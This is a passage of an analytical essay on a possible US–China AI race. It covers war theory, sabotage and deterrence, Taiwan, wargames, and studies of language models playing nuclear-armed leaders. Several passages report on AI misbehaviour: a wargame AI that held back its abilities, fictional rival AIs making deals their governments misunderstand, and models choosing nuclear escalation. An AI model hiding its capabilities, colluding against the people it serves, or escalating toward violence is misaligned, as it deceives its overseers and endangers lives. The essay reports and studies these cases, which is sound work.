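It still matters whether the original belief was true. If China races mainly because it thinks America is racing, their situation resembles the first example, and visible restraint by one side could make the other less suspicious. If each thinks that winning alone would let the winner dominate, reassurance will do little, and they would need an agreement under which neither side gains by cheating.

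The answer also affects what one side can do alone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories take AGI more seriously than most people believe but see themselves as fast followers. American firms accuse some of them of training on the output of American models. A follower that depends on the leader would probably slow down somewhat if the leader did, which is a reason to doubt the argument, made by many Americans, that their country cannot slow down because China won't. A Chinese slowdown becomes less likely as the gap closes, because a laboratory that has almost caught up can soon continue without a leader.

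## How fear of losing can lead to sabotage and preventive war

A project that expects to lose a race and considers that outcome unacceptable may try to stop the leader instead of speeding up. A firm can lobby or sue, while a state can also use spies, hackers and missiles, and may consider a preventive attack. But war harms both sides, so fear of losing is not enough to explain it.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Suppose two states must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War would leave each with $30 on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a share a of the prize and B a share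 b, both prefer any deal that gives A between p − a and p + b. Such deals exist as long as the states can divide the prize and their leaders are not risk-seeking.

Greed and hostility therefore do not fully explain a war between rational leaders, because something must also prevent them from agreeing on one of these deals. Fearon considers private information, indivisible stakes and unenforceable promises as possible obstacles.

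### Why a deal might fail

One problem is private information, meaning what each side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't. If both states in the example felt certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100. They could talk it over, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Proving that strength may also require revealing something that works only if it stays secret, such as a plan for a surprise attack.

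AI could make this worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory, notes that satellite images give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but not of the algorithms it runs. A state could demonstrate its AI's skill at hacking, but that would help the target find and fix the flaws it exploited. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. But in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Fearon suggests that states unsure whether their own systems work may be less willing to start a complicated military operation.

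Fearon favours indivisible stakes least among his explanations for war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the loser's supporters can accept money or land instead, and rivals can take turns or draw lots. Being first to superintelligence also looks indivisible, but it is easier to share what people want from superintelligence, such as income, medicines, security and a say in how its owner uses it. The leading project could promise others a share of all these, but the others might not believe the promise.

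This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to exploit that power in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

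Advanced AI could create an extreme commitment problem. States have some reason to keep treaties today because they may lose trade and allies if they break them. According to the forum post, a state that builds superintelligence alone has a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If it gained that advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its earlier promises.

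### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not Fearon's. A state and its rival divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war in the first period, but the rival's chance rises to 0.9 after that. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in that period and every later one, and the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 in each of those periods.

1. If the declining side fights at once, it can expect half the prize for ten periods, which is worth 5. The war costs it 1, which leaves 4.
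2. If it waits, the most that the rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. After the shift it would have a 0.1 chance of winning, and the war would cost it 0.1 per period. Fighting would then be worth nothing, so the rival can take the whole prize in all nine remaining periods without provoking a war.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, and the declining side attacks.

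The rival loses too. It also expects 4 from an immediate war, while an equal split for all ten periods would give each side 5. Both would accept that split if somebody could enforce it.

Whether the two sides can reach a deal depends on the size of the shift. If the rival's chance of winning will rise only to 0.55, fighting later is still worth 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 per period to the declining side, so the rival must leave it at least 3.15 over the remaining nine periods. If the declining side also gets the whole prize in the first period, waiting can be worth 4.15, more than the 4 it would get by fighting now, so a deal is possible. Peace becomes impossible once the rival's chance is due to rise above about 0.57.

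Fearon's own version has infinitely many periods, each counting δ times as much as the one before. The declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is the declining side's cost of war. This can happen even when both sides know all these values.

### What compatible goals would change

So far the declining side has cared only about its own share. Suppose it also values each unit the rival gets at 1 − e, where e is enmity, as in the race models. With the large shift, from 0.5 to 0.9, fighting at once is worth 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e) − 0.1 per period, or 9 − 5e over all ten periods. Waiting is worth 1 in the first period and 1 − e in each of the other nine, when the rival takes everything, for a total of 10 − 9e. Attacking is therefore better than waiting only when e is above 0.25.

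| Enmity (e) | Fighting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

When enmity is low, peace holds without treaties or inspections. Even if the rival can take the whole prize, the declining side accepts this because the rival will use it mostly for purposes they share. Some enmity is compatible with peace. Britain and France could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons, but neither plans a war to remove the other's ability to do so.

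Goodwill between rivals is hard to rely on. The declining side has to judge how its rival will behave once nobody can restrain it, and a friendly government may lose the next election. The goodwill also has to exist between the people who could order an attack. Friendships between American and Chinese researchers will not prevent a war if their governments expect the worst of each other.

Compatible goals also do little to reassure someone who expects a rival to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even a state's allies would have reason to fear its reckless attempt at superintelligence, because the resulting AI could threaten them too. Friendly relations might still help indirectly by making it easier for states to let each other inspect their work.

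### Export controls as a hostile move

Some moves against a rival project are legal and nonviolent. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. An American official may see such controls as an alternative to force, but to China they can look like an attempt to bring about the power shift in the worked example.

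A measure short of war can give its target a reason to fight soon. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan bought most of its oil from America and had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided they had to either give way or fight before the oil ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. China is in a far less desperate position than Japan was, since it makes some chips itself and its economy can run without the best ones. Japan was also already fighting a war of conquest. The two cases would be more alike if Beijing came to believe that computing power over the next year or two would decide everything.

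Export controls can also make war less likely, because a government that is comfortably ahead has little reason to bomb the project behind it. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe and let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let the United States get that far without launching a preventive war. They also point out that the United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm it with acceptable losses.

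Selling the chips can also shift the balance of power. Fearon describes bargains in which the object being bargained over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Similarly, a concession on chips today could strengthen the rival in later negotiations. Small, reversible steps would reduce this problem, because Fearon's argument about territory applies only when even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the balance of power.

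### From spying to strikes

Espionage can calm a rivalry as well as inflame it. A state that knows what its rival is doing has less need to assume the worst. If it can also steal the rival's models, it has less reason to destroy them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks that China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first and then put the results to better use. A preventive attack would probably be counterproductive for a state with that strategy.

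Beyond espionage, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (secretly corrupting an AI model) to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that, by default, states may threaten each other's AI projects in this way. States have done much the same to nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

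Sabotage favours whoever moves first, because the victim can repair a flaw once it knows about it. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No deal is safe from a surprise attack if striking first, rather than being struck, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the value of what is at stake. If those costs were 10 per cent for each side, this would happen if a state could expect to win 65 per cent of the time by striking first and only 40 per cent after being struck. Fearon doubts that this alone starts many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

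### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this danger could become a source of stability. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which each state holds back from an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

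Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack after it happens. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building only if everything else failed. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on this sequence in advance, tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and avoid protecting their own data centres so heavily that only a missile could stop a project.

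Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. Its defenders predict that states will be willing and able to sabotage each other's AI projects, and recommend that states keep their projects vulnerable to sabotage so that no state panics.

Any such system needs a threshold for action. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could identify which step should trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI does without people. They add that deterrence can work with vague limits, since nobody has tested exactly how damaging a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But AI already speeds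 up AI research, and if people hand over the rest of the work gradually, a rival may find it hard to tell when a project has crossed the line.

States must also detect a dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could hide data centres underground or spread the work over many sites, and that a rival who could see the buildings might still misjudge the project's abilities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and that security at most laboratories is lax. Their answer is persuasive for the giant training centres that firms build now, but less so for a project that needs fewer chips because it has a better algorithm. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, also fears that a self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that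 most projections expect this to take months or years.

Even a successful attack might not achieve much, because the owners can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a state that races still has a 20 per cent chance of getting what it wants, and no chance if it gives up. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a state only if it would lose more than the project itself, or if it would gain something by holding back.

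Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. Sabotage would slow that state down, force it to spend money on protection and show others how seriously to take it. That is reasonable, but it makes MAIM a way to delay a project by force rather than a stable balance in which nobody needs to use it.

The threat of sabotage may also lack credibility. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that risk before attacking even one American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to tolerate sabotage more as they understand superintelligence better, and they describe it as self-defence against a bid for total power. But that change could be dangerous. Almost everyone now regards training an AI as normal business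 and bombing a data centre as an outrage. If governments came to see a large training run as an act of war, a mistaken report of one could start a conflict.

Mueller suggests that a state can discourage attacks by hardening its facilities, hiding them and keeping spares. This advice conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy protection as a provocation. Leaving a data centre vulnerable exposes it to thieves and terrorists as well as foreign governments, but if it is fortified, a frightened rival must either accept the project or use much greater force. Protection against theft seems worth having either way, because stolen models could spread to people whom nobody can deter.

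The dispute is only partly about force, since MIRI's own position also allows it. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries which had agreed to a moratorium should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted that threat to enforce an international agreement with known rules, whereas under MAIM a state could decide for itself that its rival had gone too far.

### How likely is a preventive war?

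Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want their country to race assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, the other side also knows what it would lose and has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. If governments do not understand the advantage, they are less likely to attack, but they are also less likely to start an all-out race, so there is less need to hurry.

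The argument shows an inconsistency in many calls to race, but a motive for war does not make war likely. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical, that officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might fail. They add that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, a point they support with a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues give their verdict in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

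Nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses an attacker can expect from war. In the worked example with e = 1, the declining side would do better to wait if each side's losses from war were more than 0.4 per period instead of 0.1, even with its rival's chance of winning about to reach 0.9. If the losses from a nuclear war were ten times the value of the prize, even a 4 per cent chance of causing one would bring the expected losses to 0.4. The example assumes that the worst result of waiting is to get nothing, but leaders who believe that a rival's AI will kill everyone may see little difference between that and nuclear war.

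Nuclear weapons also limit what the winner of an AI race could do, and Fearon relies mainly on this argument in his chapter on AI. To dominate a nuclear state, the winner would have to destroy that state's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys and choose its moves by tossing coins, and no intelligence would have the information needed to predict the tosses. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by torpedo or already smuggled into a city. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, losing the race is less frightening and there is much less reason for a preventive attack.

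Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals, and that a new threat to nuclear forces could set off a dangerous arms race even if the forces survived. He also has no settled view on AI that acts as a threat in its own right. Rendall and colleagues think he is too quick to discount superintelligence because it is hard to define, since a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about the limits of superintelligence to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't support any particular estimate. For AI that is only moderately better than people, Fearon's list of practical obstacles is strong evidence that a nuclear state could still defend itself.

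But leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller stresses, and they could attack because of an advantage that does not exist. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think governments would be most tempted to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The danger extends beyond the two leading countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Mueller adds that a state that already has AGI might attack others to keep its lead.

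Covert sabotage is more likely than open war because it takes few resources and its victims may never identify the attacker. Mueller considers this anonymity a serious weakness of deterrence by retaliation, since a government that expects to escape blame has little to fear. Sabotage can also lead to war by mistake. Frontier training runs fail for ordinary reasons, but engineers who know that a rival has been poisoning models may suspect an attack when their own code is at fault.

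### Taiwan

An AI race could also make the older dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. China claims the island as part of its territory, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons without making clear whether it would defend the island. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

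A war over Taiwan would probably stop chip production there, which would hurt American AI firms badly and also damage China, whose industry buys many Taiwanese chips of other kinds. These losses give both countries a reason to avoid war, but American export controls weaken China's reason. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, it loses less when the factories stop, and it may even gain ground on the United States, which depends on them. If the United States made more chips at home, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, China would gain less by cutting off the supply, but the United States would also have one less reason to defend Taiwan.

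Invading Taiwan would be a poor way for China to try to win the AI race. Taiwan's chip factories need foreign machines, materials and engineers, so China could not count on running them after a conquest. Losing the factories would not shut down data centres that already have their chips. It would slow the next generation of AI models much more than the present one, so a government that expected superintelligence within months would gain little. The race is more likely to make both sides less willing to back down in a crisis that begins for other reasons, such as a blockade or a declaration of independence.

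A war that began over Taiwan could then reach the AI projects. Mueller points out that either country might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or reduce its military strength, even if AI had not caused the war. Fearon thinks that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion, though he notes that Chinese missiles already threaten those forces and that the forces would be safer if dispersed. Nuclear deterrence offers less protection here than against the conquest of either country. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If both governments believed that Taiwan's chips would decide who controlled superintelligence, both would have reason to accept more risk.

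## What simulated AI races and crises show

No government has yet had to choose between losing an AI race and taking a dangerous gamble, so nobody knows how leaders would behave. Researchers have tried to find out by having people play rival projects and having language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, play national leaders.

### Games with human players

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams run governments and technology firms, choose which AI research to fund, and can negotiate with or spy on each other. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The technology firms usually ended up racing, and hacking was widespread, mostly for espionage. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

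In the simulations, several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so no team dominated. That is some evidence against the belief that whoever comes second loses everything. But the rules of a game determine how easily a laggard can catch up, so the result partly reflects the designers' assumptions. Facilitators' memories are also not a reliable measure of how often teams cooperated.

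The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a race between the United States and China. Players act as governments, laboratories and the AIs themselves. The AI player draws the AIs' goals at random, so the others don't know whether the AIs are on their side. In one later game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about extinction. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, while everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won easily, and China had much less leverage than the United States had in the other game. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which government is worried about extinction.

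In one game, the Western AI had good goals but held back its abilities, and the other Western players, who could not see its goals, wrongly assumed it was hostile. In another game, AIs with bad goals faced the same problem as their makers and refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them.

RAND has run more exercises, but to study a different question, namely what the American government should do in a crisis. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios. The players act as a committee of senior American security officials and recommend a response. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, China has a crash programme to build advanced AI and an American company asks Washington for support. Players often favoured investment to remove the bottlenecks holding American companies back. They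 also had to judge technical claims about both countries' AI, and wanted the government to get better at doing so. Because all the players are on the American side, the exercise cannot show whether the two countries would have struck a deal.

Most people who join AI simulation games already take advanced AI seriously, and the people who write the rules usually expect a race. Players also don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start. Real leaders might be more careful because lives are at stake, though concern for their own careers might make them less careful.

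### An experiment with money at stake

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to race. They recruited players online, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other, under these rules:

1. In every round, both players choose at the same time. Safe work moves a player one step forward and unsafe work one and a half.
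2. Unsafe work also pays more. It earns 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe work earns 1 and 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average.
4. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players tie, they split the prize.
5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

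The rules imply the following average earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, unsafe work is better whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player who must stick to one choice does best by matching the rival. Two players who trust each other to work safely can then earn 59 each, but a player who expects the other to be unsafe does better by being unsafe too. Two states that race only out of suspicion are in the same position.

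After the first round, players worked unsafely 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but players were not. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

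The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a player would work unsafely more than doubled if the rival had just done so. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Being behind was clearly associated with unsafe choices only when both players had just worked safely, and only in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting.

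The experiment also leaves out the main danger of an AI race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results don't show how people would choose if their carelessness could kill everyone else.

### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in charge of invented nations. The models could sign trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons, sometimes suddenly.

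Newer models did worse in a harder test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military targets, in 95 per cent of games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

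Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. A leader that escalates this far may therefore end up in all-out war by accident, even if it intends to stop short of it.

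A larger study had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 76 crises involving real countries. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

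GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference between their results. Part of the difference comes from how Payne counted nuclear use. His games lasted about 16 turns, and a single strike made the whole game count as nuclear. But a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in only about 28 per cent of such games, and GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the situation the models were in. Payne's leaders faced an opponent who kept escalating, and some were told that the opportunity might not come again, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one piece of advice at a time.

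It is therefore hard to say whether newer models are more or less warlike than those of 2024, because the rules of the simulations changed too. Comparisons with people are also rare. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated war between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but they have no human answers to their own questions. They also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, so a government that relied on such advice might get a different answer by changing the language.

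Seven of the nine nuclear states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI models could still affect those decisions through the reports and options they prepare. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in one out of five answers could make such threats seem normal.

### Would rival AI systems carry on the conflict?

An AI that faithfully serves one side in a conflict may continue it even if it has no quarrel of its own. In Payne's simulations, shared training didn't guarantee peace between copies of the same model in opposing roles. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

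In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested a simpler conflict in 320 games. In each round, a model either attacks or does nothing. The round is a prisoner's dilemma, so each model does better by attacking, but all of them do better if none attack than if all do. When the game had no known end, 65 per cent of two-player games and 81 per cent of three-player games ended in war. When the models knew that the game would last ten rounds, every game ended in war, as theory predicts. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so each player has a reason to attack in it. Since players can expect that attack whatever they do, they also have a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start.

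Letting two models send each other public messages cut the rate of war to 42.5 per cent. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity. But nearly all the wars in these games began in the first round, before either side could read a message. Much of the drop must therefore have come from the prospect of exchanging messages.

AI systems could also have goals that nobody gave them. In both endings of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal that at least one of their governments misunderstands. The story illustrates how peace between AIs could come at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. Another fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, imagines rival AIs struggling for power.

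Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, doubt that intelligence alone would keep very capable AIs from going to war, even though war wastes resources that both sides could use. In 2022 Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argued that even AIs that negotiate excellently could fight if they could not prove what they knew or bind themselves to a promise, two of the obstacles that Fearon found between states. Some AIs might also want to harm a rival as an end in itself. Others might commit to a demand too early. If two AIs must divide 100 units and each irrevocably demands 60 before hearing from the other, they cannot reach a deal.

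Two AIs could also fail to cooperate because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose they can choose a plan that gives the first 8 units and the second 3, or a plan that gives each of them 5. The first has learned that the plan with the largest total is fair, and the second that equal shares are fair. Each has also learned to refuse unfair offers so that it can't be exploited. Each therefore rejects the other's plan, and they end up with nothing, though both would have gained from either plan. Developers could avoid this by training their AIs to deal with other notions of fairness, but rival projects that train their systems in secret may not discover the mismatch until those systems negotiate with each other.

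The best reason for optimism is that a computer program can be inspected in a way that a human leader's mind cannot. Suppose two programs each contain the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise don't". If each can read the other, they will cooperate, and an owner who secretly rewrites one to cheat will lose the other's cooperation. Two states could in principle solve a commitment problem this way, by handing a decision to a system that both had examined.

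Today's models are much harder to examine than that. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions, and a government could show inspectors one model and use another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* considers two countries that sign an arms control agreement but each consult their own AI about what to do. According to the paper, there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

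Inspectors could question a model instead of reading it, but they would need to ask many times. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis to the same model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. Inspectors would also have to test the model under the right kind of pressure. GPT-5.2 would have seemed the most peaceful of the three models to someone who saw only Payne's games without a deadline.

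## Battleships: a race before 1914 and a treaty after 1918

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships in the years before the First World War, and every attempt to agree on limits failed. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting battleships. The technology had changed little, so it cannot explain why only the second rivalry ended in a treaty.

### The race with Germany

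In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones. Battle cruisers were faster than battleships but had thinner armour. Tirpitz wanted a fleet that, even if it could not defeat the whole Royal Navy, could damage it so badly that Britain would rather treat Germany as an equal than fight.

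Britain's rule, the "two-power standard", was to have more capital ships than the next two navies combined. If Britain had 30 ships and Germany reached its goal of 20, Britain could meet this standard only if the third-largest navy had fewer than ten. The two countries' ideas of safety were therefore nearly incompatible.

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than any other battleship and carried ten 12-inch guns when most had four. Britain's large lead over Germany in older battleships now counted for much less, and Germany could compete almost from a fresh start by building the new type, known as dreadnoughts. Britain had reasons to go first, since other navies were planning similar ships and British yards could build faster. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which links the Baltic to the North Sea, and Germany did not finish widening it until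 1914.

Tirpitz answered with a 1906 law that provided for three large ships a year and a 1908 law that raised the rate to four a year for four years. Britain ordered only two in 1908 because its Liberal government wanted to spend the money on social reform.

### The scare of 1909

Late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, heard that German yards were already collecting materials for ships they were not due to start until April. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the government had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and was alarmed that 17 now seemed likely and 21 possible, while Britain would have 18.

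Anyone could see a hull in a shipyard, but guns and turrets took longer to make, so a country that ordered them early could finish its ships sooner than a count of hulls would suggest. The armaments firm Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns, had been expanding for years. In 1906 a British naval attaché, Philip Dumas, had estimated that German yards could build nine battleships and three battle cruisers in under three years.

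Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in 1909 that "we do not know, as we thought we did," how fast Germany was building. Hansard (1910), the official record of debates, shows an opponent quoting these words a year later as an extraordinary admission. The Admiralty asked for six new ships. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then ministers who wanted to save money, would accept only four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", Britain built eight.

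In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts, counting battle cruisers. Part of the reason for the early orders was harmless, as the Schichau yard in Danzig had asked for a contract in advance to avoid laying off workers. Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians suspect the Admiralty of using the scare to get money. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty had been collecting evidence of German capacity since 1905 and did not simply believe interested parties. When H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, reported on Krupp's expansion in 1906, a senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The evidence of German capacity was fairly good, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence of what Germany would build, as American politicians did with Soviet missiles fifty years later.

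Britain had less trouble paying for the mistake than Germany had paying for the race. Lloyd George raised taxes, which set off a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. The navy's budget for 1910–11 was £40.6 million, which McKenna himself called "gigantic" in the debate recorded in Hansard, and it rose to about £51 million by 1914. The German government struggled to get new taxes through its parliament and also had to pay for Europe's strongest army. By the outbreak of war Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an encyclopedia article by the historian Dirk Bönker. Germany therefore had 58 per cent of the British number, short of the two thirds that Tirpitz wanted.

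### Why the talks failed

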